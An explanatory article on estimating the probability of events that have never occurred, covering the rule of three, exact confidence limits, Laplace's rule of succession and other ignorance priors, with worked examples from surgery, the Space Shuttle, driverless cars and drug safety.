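# How to estimate the probability of events that have never yet occurred

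## What a record of no occurrences can tell you

The usual way to estimate an event's probability is to divide the number of times it has occurred by the number of opportunities it had to occur. If it has never occurred, the result is zero, however many opportunities there were. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. It arises when people have to estimate the risk of a fatal crash at an airline that has never had one, a serious side effect that did not appear in a vaccine trial, or a kind of technological disaster that has never happened.

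Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 30 times without losing a patient. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons in this position, when keyhole surgery was spreading and teams were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations. *How to do it*, an article on difficult thyroid operations, describes how the problem also arises in practice when a new senior surgeon has to obtain patients' consent for complications that have not yet occurred in the surgeon's own practice.

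The observed frequency, 0/30, is a poor forecast for the next patient. It would be 0% after one operation or 10,000, so it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. It also implies that a death is impossible, which every surgeon knows is false. And a surgeon whose true death rate is well above zero could easily perform 30 operations without a death. If the rate were 3%, about 40% of surgeons would have no deaths in their first 30 operations.

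A trial is one opportunity for the event to occur, here one operation. Exposure is the total opportunity observed, measured in trials, years, miles or another unit. A zero record is a stretch of observation in which the event did not occur. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of exposure that the event occurs now, given that it has not occurred yet.

What counts as a trial is partly a matter of choice, and that choice determines what the resulting number means. The forecasting model explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* treats each calendar year as one trial at building artificial general intelligence. Cook's blog post *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* discusses a proofreader who finds no typos in 200 pages and concludes that probably fewer than 1.5% of pages contain one. A reader objected that 200 clean sentences would give the same 1.5%.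 Cook agreed, but replied that one figure is a probability per page and the other is a probability per sentence.

The surgeon also knew something before the first operation, perhaps the death rate of the older procedure. A prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible hazard rates before taking the record into account, and a posterior is the set they hold afterward.

### The chance of seeing nothing

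If every operation carries the same chance p of a death, and one outcome does not affect another, then one operation passes without a death with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and n with probability

(1 − p)^n.

Exposure often comes in continuous units such as hours or years. In that case, let r be the hazard rate and T the exposure, and cut T into m short slices, each with a chance rT/m of the event. The chance that nothing happens in any slice is (1 − rT/m)^m, and as the slices get shorter this approaches

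exp(−rT).

When the rate is small, the two formulas give nearly the same result, such as 74.0% and 74.1% for 30 operations at a death rate of 1%. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of the record. The table gives it for five possible death rates. The last column shows the posterior of someone who initially thought the five rates equally probable. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood and rescaling the results to total 100% gives this posterior.

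| Death rate per operation | Chance of no deaths in 30 operations | Posterior, from a prior of 20% on each rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 40% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 45% |

Thirty operations without a death all but rule out a death rate of 20%. Such a record is nearly 800 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at 20%. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, even though 1% is ten times as high.

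Geer (2015), writing on computer security, said that members of the public tend to answer warnings of a digital Pearl Harbor by saying that if it were all that likely, it would have happened by now. This is a sound argument against a high rate but a much weaker one against a low rate, which may still be enough to worry about if the damage would be large.

A record of no occurrences over a period T does little to distinguish between rates below roughly 1/T. The chance of such a record is exp(−1), or 37%, if the hazard rate is exactly 1/T, and 100% if the rate is zero. The likelihood therefore varies by a factor of at most 2.7 across this range, while the rates themselves can differ by factors of thousands. Anyone who names a particular rate below 1/T is relying mostly on a prior. For the surgeon, 1/T is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. Suppose a colleague thinks the death rate is equally likely to be 1%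 or 0.1%. After 30 operations without a death, the colleague should assign a 57% probability to the lower rate. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 331 operations without a death.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without such a loss. A run of 24 safe flights has a probability of 79% at the engineers' figure and is practically certain at the managers' figure. The record was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure, which made it weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000. Feynman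 argued against the managers' figure from other evidence, such as the failure rate of earlier rockets and the damage that engineers had found after safe flights.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how strong the prior has to be. In their example, a safety-critical program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer needs to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing, and the 1,000 hours raise that to 50%. Another such prior starts at 49.9%. The observer must therefore have been almost that confident in the program before the test.

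Some methods seem to get around this by turning n directly into a best estimate. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, a note on a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman in a process-safety journal, reports that Freeman found 13 ways to assign a frequency to an event that has not happened. Two of the formulas he recommends, 1/(3n) and 1.3863/(2n), give 1.1% and 2.3% a year after 30 quiet years. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), which would give 1.3%. All three estimates are below 1/n, a range where the data give hardly any reason to prefer one over another.

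Quigley and colleagues apply their formula to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then saw no preventable deaths in 50 patients, against a national rate of 1%. The formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they read as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But if the hospital's rate had stayed at 1%, it would still have had about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients, so the result is weak evidence of improvement.

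### How high, how likely next time, and how soon

People who ask about the probability of an unprecedented event may want to know how high its rate could be, how likely it is on the next trial, or when it will first occur. These questions have different answers, and much confusion comes from answering one when another was asked.

The usual way to judge how high the rate could be is to calculate an upper confidence limit, the highest rate we would not reject at a stated confidence level, usually 95%, after seeing no occurrences. The rule of three approximates the 95% limit as 3/n, where n is the number of trials. For the surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations, this gives about 10%. If the death rate were higher than that, 30 operations would produce at least one death more than 95% of the time. The 10% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the death rate.

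The chance of a death at the next operation is the average of the possible rates, each weighted by its posterior probability. The posterior in the table gives 1.2%. Laplace's rule, which starts from a different prior and puts the chance on the next trial at 1/(n+2), gives 3.1%. Both estimates are above zero but far below the ceiling.

Even if you know the rate of an event, the date of its first occurrence is uncertain. Suppose the surgeon knew that the death rate was exactly 1%. On average, the first death would come at the 100th operation from now, but there would be about a 10% chance of it coming within the next 11 operations and about a 10% chance of it taking more than 229. Not knowing the exact rate makes the date even more uncertain.

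Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that different methods can give very different answers from the same record. In their example, radiologists give 167 patients a new contrast agent, and none has a serious reaction. The older agent caused such a reaction in 0.15% of patients. The observed frequency for the new agent is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. They then choose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. Updating this prior with the 167 patients gives a 0.022% chance that the next patient will have a serious reaction.

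That is about a seventh of the starting figure, even though the old agent's rate was already well below 1 in 167. The drop is so large because the prior gives only about a 6% probability to rates above 1 in 167, but those rates supply some 85% of its average, and they are the ones that 167 patients without an event count against. A record of no occurrences can therefore greatly lower the estimated chance of an event on the next trial if much of that chance came from a small possibility that the rate was high. How much came from that possibility depends on the prior.

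Using an upper bound as the estimate for the next trial can do real harm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the programme had not yet recorded a false positive. If the rate is set at the rule-of-three upper bound, 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder is just under 2%. With a posterior mean that drew on expert knowledge of the test, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. With the observed frequency of zero, it is 100%. Using the upper bound therefore understated the chance that she was ill, even though a high false-positive rate seems the cautious choice.

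### The steps of an estimate

An estimate goes more smoothly in a fixed order, because each step uses the results of the ones before it.

1. Define the event, precisely enough that two observers would agree on whether it had occurred. A loose definition can manufacture a zero record. When cracks appeared in turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines, the US aviation regulator's practice would have counted each crack as a failure. Feynman describes how the engines' certifiers came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

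2. Choose the unit of exposure and the start date, which is the moment from which exposure counts, ideally when the event first became possible. The surgeon could count operations, or months of follow-up if some deaths come late.

3. Bound the rate with an upper confidence limit. This needs no prior, so people who disagree about everything else can usually accept it.

4. Choose a prior and write down the reasons for it. Winkler and colleagues took theirs from the older contrast agent; the surgeon could start from the death rate of the older procedure.

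5. Check for a changing hazard and for missing reports. The formula exp(−rT) assumes a constant rate, and a surgeon who operated on the healthiest patients first has not met that condition. Reports are a separate worry. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any claim of zero events how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In software this check has gained importance. As Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out, faster computers have made very long tests affordable, so more of the remaining doubt concerns whether the test equipment would recognise a failure.

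6. Add evidence from near misses, occurrences that completed some but not all of the steps leading to the event. On several shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Feynman took the erosion as a warning, since the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all.

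7. Report a range, together with the priors behind it. The surgeon could tell the next patient that no one has died in 30 operations, that the risk of death is probably somewhere between 1% and 3%, depending on what one assumed at the start, and that the record alone cannot exclude a risk of nearly 10%.

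## Bounding the rate with the rule of three and exact limits

The chance of a zero record over n trials, (1 − p)^n, falls as the rate p rises. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations, this gives 9.5%.

The rule of three approximates the exact limit. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This approximation always overestimates the limit, by about 5% of its value at n = 30 and by more in smaller samples.

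Jovanovic and Levy re-examined the rule in 1997. They started from a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely and arrived at 3/(n + 1), according to Winkler and colleagues. This version is also closer to the exact limit in small samples, as the table shows.

| Trials without the event | Exact 95% limit | 3/n | 3/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 27.3% |
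| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 14.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2.97% |

Nobody seems to know who invented the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The usual reference is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

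Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb had been reported in any of the series, but the upper limits on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One team had concluded that keyhole surgery was the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues called such statements premature or even irresponsible if based on a single study.

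### Other confidence levels and continuous time

At a confidence level C, the multiplier that replaces 3 is −ln(1 − C).

| Confidence level | Multiplier | Exact limit after 30 trials without the event |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1.61 | 5.2% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 7.4% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 9.5% |
| 97.5% | 3.69 | 11.6% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 14.2% |

The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula with an adjustable confidence level for early trials of new treatments, where groups are small and safety is the main concern.

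Statistical software often gives a limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because many programs use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and can't be wrong, but the method still finds the upper limit by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives 11.6% for the surgeon. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the company's statistics program does this for consistency with intervals for nonzero counts. Users who want a true 95% limit at zero can select a 90% interval.

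Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide when no events have been observed. But it can be justified if the analyst would have used a two-sided interval had the event occurred. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to methods that people adopt only after seeing a zero. The objection has some merit here, because an analyst who uses 3/n after a zero and Clopper-Pearson otherwise will miss the true rate about 6% of the time, rather than 5%, if that rate is just above 3/n. Choosing the method before looking at the data avoids this problem.

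In continuous time, if events occur at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in a period T is exp(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate, r = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. Thirty years without an event therefore give an upper limit of about 0.1 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in any one year is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%, the same as the exact limit for 30 trials. The bound becomes very loose over longer periods. After 30 years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one event in the next 30 years is also 95%.

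### How much quiet exposure a safety claim needs

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of trials without the event needed to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below p. This number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. To claim a death rate below 1%, a surgeon needs 299 operations in a row without a death. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the surgeon needs 2,995.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components,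 about 64 million miles would be enough.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatality. That record gives an upper limit of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate, so it provided almost no evidence that the cars matched human drivers on fatalities. The cars also nearly always had trained operators ready to take over, so the record reflects the combined performance of car and operator.

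Readers can check a newer mileage claim the same way, by dividing 300 by the number of millions of miles driven without a death. The result is the upper limit in deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with 100 million such miles has a limit of 3, still nearly three times the human rate. If one person has died, the multiplier rises from 3.00 to 4.74. This is the value of x at which the chance of seeing at most one event, exp(−x)(1 + x), falls to 5%. The fleet then needs about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, and after two deaths it needs about 580 million.

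The human fatality rate used as a benchmark has to cover the same kind of driving as the fleet being tested. Kalra and Paddock's figure covers all vehicles, including motorcycles, which have a fatality rate about 20 times the overall one. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage. A fleet that keeps to certain streets, or stays off the road in bad weather, must be compared with the human rate under the same conditions.

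Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The chance would be 22% for a fleet with half the human fatality rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. A regulator who required a death-free record would therefore reject many fleets that were safer than human drivers.

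Measuring the fatality rate takes far more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Less serious events provide evidence much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher than theirs. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are already on the road.

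### Why the limit is not an estimate

The 95% in a 95% limit means that the method gives a limit above the true rate at least 95% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below any particular limit. Thirty operations without a death always give a limit of 9.5%, which is correct for every surgeon with that record whose true death rate is 5% and wrong for every one whose true rate is 12%. The 95% guarantee holds only because a surgeon with a 12% death rate would have such a record only about 2% of the time.

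Putting a probability on the rate requires a prior. Suppose a colleague had been 80% sure that the operation's death rate was 12%, and otherwise thought it was 1%. After 30 operations without a death, the colleague should still give about a 10% probability to the higher rate, which is above the limit. But in the contrast-agent example, the prior that Winkler and colleagues chose gives a 95% probability, after 167 patients without a serious reaction, that the rate is below 0.11%, far under the rule-of-three limit of 1.8%.

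The figure 3/n is an upper bound, not a best estimate. Using it as a best estimate assumes that the surgeon's clean record had only a one-in-twenty chance of happening. Quigley and Revie calculate that for large n it is 7.4 times their own estimate, and they call it overly conservative for this purpose. Drug regulators nevertheless tell companies to use the rule when assigning frequencies to some side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can overstate how common those effects are. In a trial of 1,000 patients, a reaction that none of them had would be assigned a frequency of 0.3%, while a reaction that one patient had would have an observed frequency of 0.1%.

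Mistaking an upper limit for the expected rate can reverse a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a hospital gives the old contrast agent to 10,000 patients a year, each serious reaction costs $100,000, and the new agent is $50 cheaper per patient. At the old agent's known rate of 0.15%, the hospital expects 15 serious reactions a year. If it uses the new agent's upper limit of 1.8% as the expected rate, it will predict 180 reactions and conclude that switching would lose about $16 million a year. With Winkler and colleagues' posterior average of 0.022%, switching would save about $1.8 million a year. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, switching would save $500,000 a year.

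The apparent loss of $16 million comes from the small size of the trial. If 1,670 patients had taken the new agent without a reaction, the same mistaken method would show a saving of about $200,000.

Adding up several upper limits overstates the risk even more. Suppose researchers looked for 20 side effects in 300 patients and found none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for each side effect. Someone who treated all 20 limits as expected rates would predict 20 side effects per 100 patients. But none of the 300 patients had any of the side effects, so the rule also gives an upper limit of 1% for the chance that a patient has at least one of them.

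The posterior average is the appropriate figure for the chance of the event on the next trial. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) used it in *The First Positive* for the newborn with the positive screening result. Follow-up tests showed that she didn't have the disorder.

The upper limit is still useful for checking a decision. If switching to the new agent would be worthwhile even at a rate of 1.8%, the hospital has little need to resolve disagreements about priors.

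### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Smith and colleagues explicitly assume this for the newborn tests, and also that every healthy baby has the same chance of a false positive. A laboratory mistake that spoiled a whole day's samples would violate independence.

Dependence between trials can make a large sample much less informative. Suppose that 300 people receive a vaccine from three batches, that contamination would harm everyone who received a dose from the affected batch, and that nobody is harmed. This gives only three independent trials of whether a batch is contaminated. The 95% upper limit on that chance is 63%, whereas 300 independent trials would have given 1%. With no events, there are no clusters to reveal the dependence, but milder reactions can reveal it if they are much more common in some batches than in others.

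If the chance of the event varies between independent trials, the limit still holds for the average chance over the trials observed, because a record of zero events is no more likely than it would be if every trial had that average chance. But the limit may not hold for the next trial. A reader of Cook's post gave the example of a book whose early chapters received more editing than the later ones. Finding no typos in the early chapters is little evidence about the rest. A driverless fleet has the same problem whenever its software changes. The problem may show up as a trend in minor errors or as a difference between the cases already observed and those still to come.

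How often the limit holds also depends on why the record ends. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* simulates a factory inspector who tests products until one is defective, then applies 3/n to the run of good ones before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, the limit was above the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended, even though each run ended just before a defect. When the inspector stopped halfway to the first defect, the limit was above the true rate more than 99.7% of the time.

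Choosing a record because it contains no events invalidates the limit. Suppose 100 surgical teams each perform 30 operations, with a true death rate of 10%. About four of the teams will have no deaths. If a journal publishes only those four records, each will give an exact upper limit of 9.5%, which is below the true rate. A limit is therefore suspect when someone has taken a zero record from a larger set without reporting the rest.

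Breitung and Maes wrote their paper after a dispute over Canadian gas pipelines. In a CBC broadcast in June 2013, one speaker called the safety of one series of pipeline joints "absolute" because no one had ever reported a failure in them. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but not zero.

The upper limit on the failure rate depends on whether the question concerns one joint or the whole line. Suppose the line has 3,000 joints and has run for 20 years without a failure. That makes 60,000 joint-years, so the upper limit for one joint is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. The line fails if any joint fails, and its 20 years without a failure give an upper limit of 3/20, or 0.15 a year. The record therefore can't rule out a failure somewhere on the line about every seven years, even though each joint seems almost perfectly safe.

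When a record shows no failures, some analysts enter one failure to be safe. Breitung and Maes object that this gives a line with no failures the same estimate as a line with one, which diverts resources without good reason. They recommend starting from a prior and, for pipelines, combining records from many sites, so that failures elsewhere in Canada inform the estimate for joints that have never failed.

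## Laplace's rule and other ignorance priors

When an event has never been observed and there is little other evidence about its rate, people often look for an ignorance prior, which is meant to express no knowledge of the rate beyond its possible range. The oldest such prior treats every probability per trial between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It leads to Laplace's rule, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774.

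Under this uniform prior, the posterior after n trials without the event is proportional to the likelihood, (1 − p)^n. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average of p under this density:

∫ p (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) × 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2).

For the surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations, this is 1/32, or 3.1%. If the event has occurred r times in n trials, the same steps give (r + 1)/(n + 2).

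Thomas Bayes, who worked on the problem before Laplace, pictured balls rolling on a table. The first ball stops at a random point and serves as a marker. Each later ball is a trial, and the event occurs if the ball stops to the left of the marker. Suppose n balls have all stopped to the right. These balls and the marker divide the table into n + 2 gaps, and the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Only one gap lies to the left of the marker, so the chance that the event occurs on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

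The formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) is also the frequency of the event after adding one imagined occurrence and one imagined non-occurrence to the record. The beta distributions, a family of priors that statisticians often use, all work this way. If a is the number of imagined occurrences and b the number of imagined non-occurrences, the chance of the event on the next trial, after n trials without one, is a/(a + b + n). These numbers need not be whole. Winkler and colleagues describe their prior for the contrast agent as equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. By using Laplace's rule, the surgeon reasons as if there had been two earlier operations and one of the patients had died. That is a pessimistic assumption for most operations, so the rule hardly expresses ignorance.

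### The sunrise, and the chance that the event is impossible

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He assumed that history began 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, earlier, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Generations of critics ridiculed him, but Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that Laplace immediately added that the number is incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Laplace intended the odds for a person who knew only the number of past sunrises. The English logician Augustus De Morgan later called such probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise.

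De Morgan meant the probability that a pattern continues. Laplace's rule tends to give too high a probability for the event that would break the pattern. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to the rule giving the event a 50% chance on the first trial. If the rule had been applied in 2003 to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, it would have given a 50% chance of collapse within a year. According to the post, the rule is acceptable when the past record is the main evidence, as it may be for how long Christianity will last.

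Under Laplace's rule, after n trials without an event, the chance of none in the next z trials is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1), which falls towards zero as z grows. Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises therefore give only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. No record could make it probable that the sun will always rise, because a uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuous range and leaves none for the single value p = 0. As Zabell says, this amounts to certainty that the event is possible, rather than neutrality.

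The remedy is to give some prior probability to the event being impossible. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) credit the idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who published it between 1919 and 1923. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version that puts part of the prior on a single value and spreads out the rest. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recovered the resulting rule in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. They say later writers had entirely forgotten it.

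Suppose that the event has a 50% chance of being impossible, and that if it is possible, every value of p is equally probable.

1. If the event is impossible, a zero record is certain. If it is possible, the chance of a zero record is the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1).

2. The two cases began with equal probability, so the posterior odds are n + 1 to 1 in favour of impossibility. The probability that the event is possible is now 1/(n + 2).

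3. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives its chance on the next trial as 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 2)².

The surgeon's estimate falls to 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. But after only 18 operations without a death, this prior also implies a 95% probability that the operation cannot kill anyone, which nobody should believe about surgery. The prior makes more sense for something like Wagenmakers and colleagues' example, the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is unproved, but mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, and there may well be none.

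The weight on impossibility doesn't have to be one half. If it is w, the chance on the next trial is

(1 − w)/[(n + 2)(nw + 1)].

Haldane's paper has a 1 in place of 1 − w, which Wagenmakers and colleagues think is probably a misprint. Even a small weight w matters once nw is no longer small. The surgeon's estimate is 0.7% at w = 10% and 2.4% at w = 1%.

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, another LessWrong post, argues for a more elaborate mixture. It objects that the uniform prior gives zero probability to processes that always or never produce the event, and to simple fractions such as 1/2. It also objects that the prior gives the range from 0 to 0.0001 the same probability as the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457, although many real processes fail only rarely. With the proposed mixture, 12 trials without an event give about a 2% chance on the next trial, against 7.1% under Laplace's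 rule. The weights come from the author's intuition, so the mixture reflects an opinion about what processes are like in general.

### Flat on which scale?

The post's last objection points to a difficulty that affects every ignorance prior. A uniform prior on p gives 90% of its probability to rates above 10%, and only 0.1% to rates below 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude could say just as reasonably that ignorance means giving each factor of ten the same probability. That prior is flat in the logarithm of p but far from flat in p. Someone else might describe the rate by its odds, p/(1 − p), and want a prior that is flat in the odds. The uniform prior on p is not, because it gives odds between 0 and 1 the same probability as all odds above 1.

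A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the rate also needs a lowest possible rate, since there are infinitely many factors of ten below any number. The answer depends heavily on this floor, and the surgeon's thirty operations can't help us choose it. The chance of a death at the next operation is 1.1% with a floor of 1 in 1,000, 0.33% with a floor of 1 in a million, and 0.19% with a floor of 1 in a billion.

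Jeffreys looked for a recipe that would give the same prior whichever scale the analyst started from, as *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) explains. His prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data can distinguish neighbouring values of a rate. For a chance per trial this is

1/√(p(1 − p)),

which is equivalent to half an imagined occurrence and half an imagined non-occurrence. After a zero record it gives 0.5/(n + 1), or 1.6% for the surgeon. It favours rates close to 0 and close to 1, so a zero record pulls the estimate down faster than it does under the uniform prior. The recipe settles the question of scale, but only for those who accept it as a definition of ignorance. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys himself gave little reason for preferring this prior to the uniform one for proportions.

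Haldane's name is also attached to a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is flat in the logarithm of the odds and unrelated to the weight on impossibility. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) builds on an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that this is the only prior to satisfy a natural requirement of invariance. Evidence that multiplies the odds by a constant shifts their logarithm by a fixed amount, which leaves a flat prior on that scale unchanged. The prior also adds no imagined cases, so its estimate is the observed frequency.

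Haldane's prior gives an estimate equal to the observed frequency, which is zero for an event that has never occurred. The prior has an infinite total, which is harmless once the data include both occurrences and non-occurrences, because the posterior then has a finite total. If every trial has gone the same way, the posterior total is infinite too, and strictly there is no posterior. The estimate of zero is a limit, approached as the number of imagined occurrences and the equal number of imagined non-occurrences added to the data shrink to zero. This limit is zero even after a single trial without the event. Jeffreys dismissed this prior as too extreme.

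The uniform prior makes every possible count of events in n trials, from 0 to n, equally probable in advance. This defence of the prior doesn't depend on a choice of scale, because rescaling the counts leaves them equally probable. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, also support the uniform prior because, among the common ignorance priors, only it and one due to Zellner give upper limits that agree with the rule of three. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, likewise finds that proposed replacements do badly when some counts are zero. However, agreement with an upper limit is only modest support for using a prior to make estimates.

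Zabell describes how the search for a unique formula gradually failed. Critics such as George Boole and Johannes von Kries attacked the principle of indifference, which treats alternatives as equally probable when we know of no reason to favour one. John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson then tried to do without the principle by assuming that the probability of an outcome should depend only on how often it had occurred and on the number of trials. For three or more possible outcomes, this assumption leads to a family of rules with a free positive number, k. In the two-outcome version, an event that has not occurred in n trials has a probability of k/(n + 2k). Setting k to 1 gives Laplace's rule, setting it to 1/2 gives Jeffreys's, and letting it approach 0 gives Haldane's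 estimate of zero. Johnson's assumptions don't determine k. Zabell concludes that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, which makes an ignorance prior a judgement like any other.

### The estimates compared

The table applies the four priors to the surgeon's 30 operations.

| Prior | Chance of a death at the next operation | Chance of at least one death in the next 31 | Rate that the posterior puts at the 95% upper limit |
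|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 3.1% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Jeffreys | 1.6% | 30% | 6.2% |
| Half on impossibility, half uniform | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Haldane, 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More data do not settle the disagreement if the event still never occurs. After 1,000 trials without the event, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,002, Jeffreys's prior gives 1 in 2,002, and a prior that puts half its weight on the event being impossible gives about 1 in a million. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* says that with more than 1,000 trials its mixture and Laplace's rule give the same answer. The difference between the two probabilities does become tiny, but for rare disasters the ratio matters more.

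Winkler and colleagues make the same point with symmetric beta priors, which amount to imagining equal numbers of occurrences and non-occurrences. They vary the number of each from nearly zero to one. The posterior 95% upper limit then ranges from just above zero to 23.8% after 10 trials without the event, and up to 13.3% after 20. They conclude that priors which conflict this much can't all be uninformative, and that the analysis can't be called objective. All these priors also imply a 50% chance that the event's rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe of a new contrast agent.

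A wider prior isn't necessarily more cautious. *Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power* (2020) compares the uniform prior with one that adds only a tenth of an imagined event and a tenth of an imagined non-event. The second prior has the larger variance, but after 19 events in 20 trials it gives the shorter interval, because most of its probability was already near 0 and 1.

Some analysts choose the uniform prior because it gives the highest of these estimates and so seems the safest. For the newborn with the positive screening result, that choice, like the rule-of-three limit, would have made the disorder look less likely, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence. The prior that Winkler and colleagues used, equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests, gave her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. With the ignorance priors, the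 same calculation gives 4.9% for the uniform prior, 9.4% for Jeffreys's and 99.9% for the one that puts half its weight on a test that never errs.

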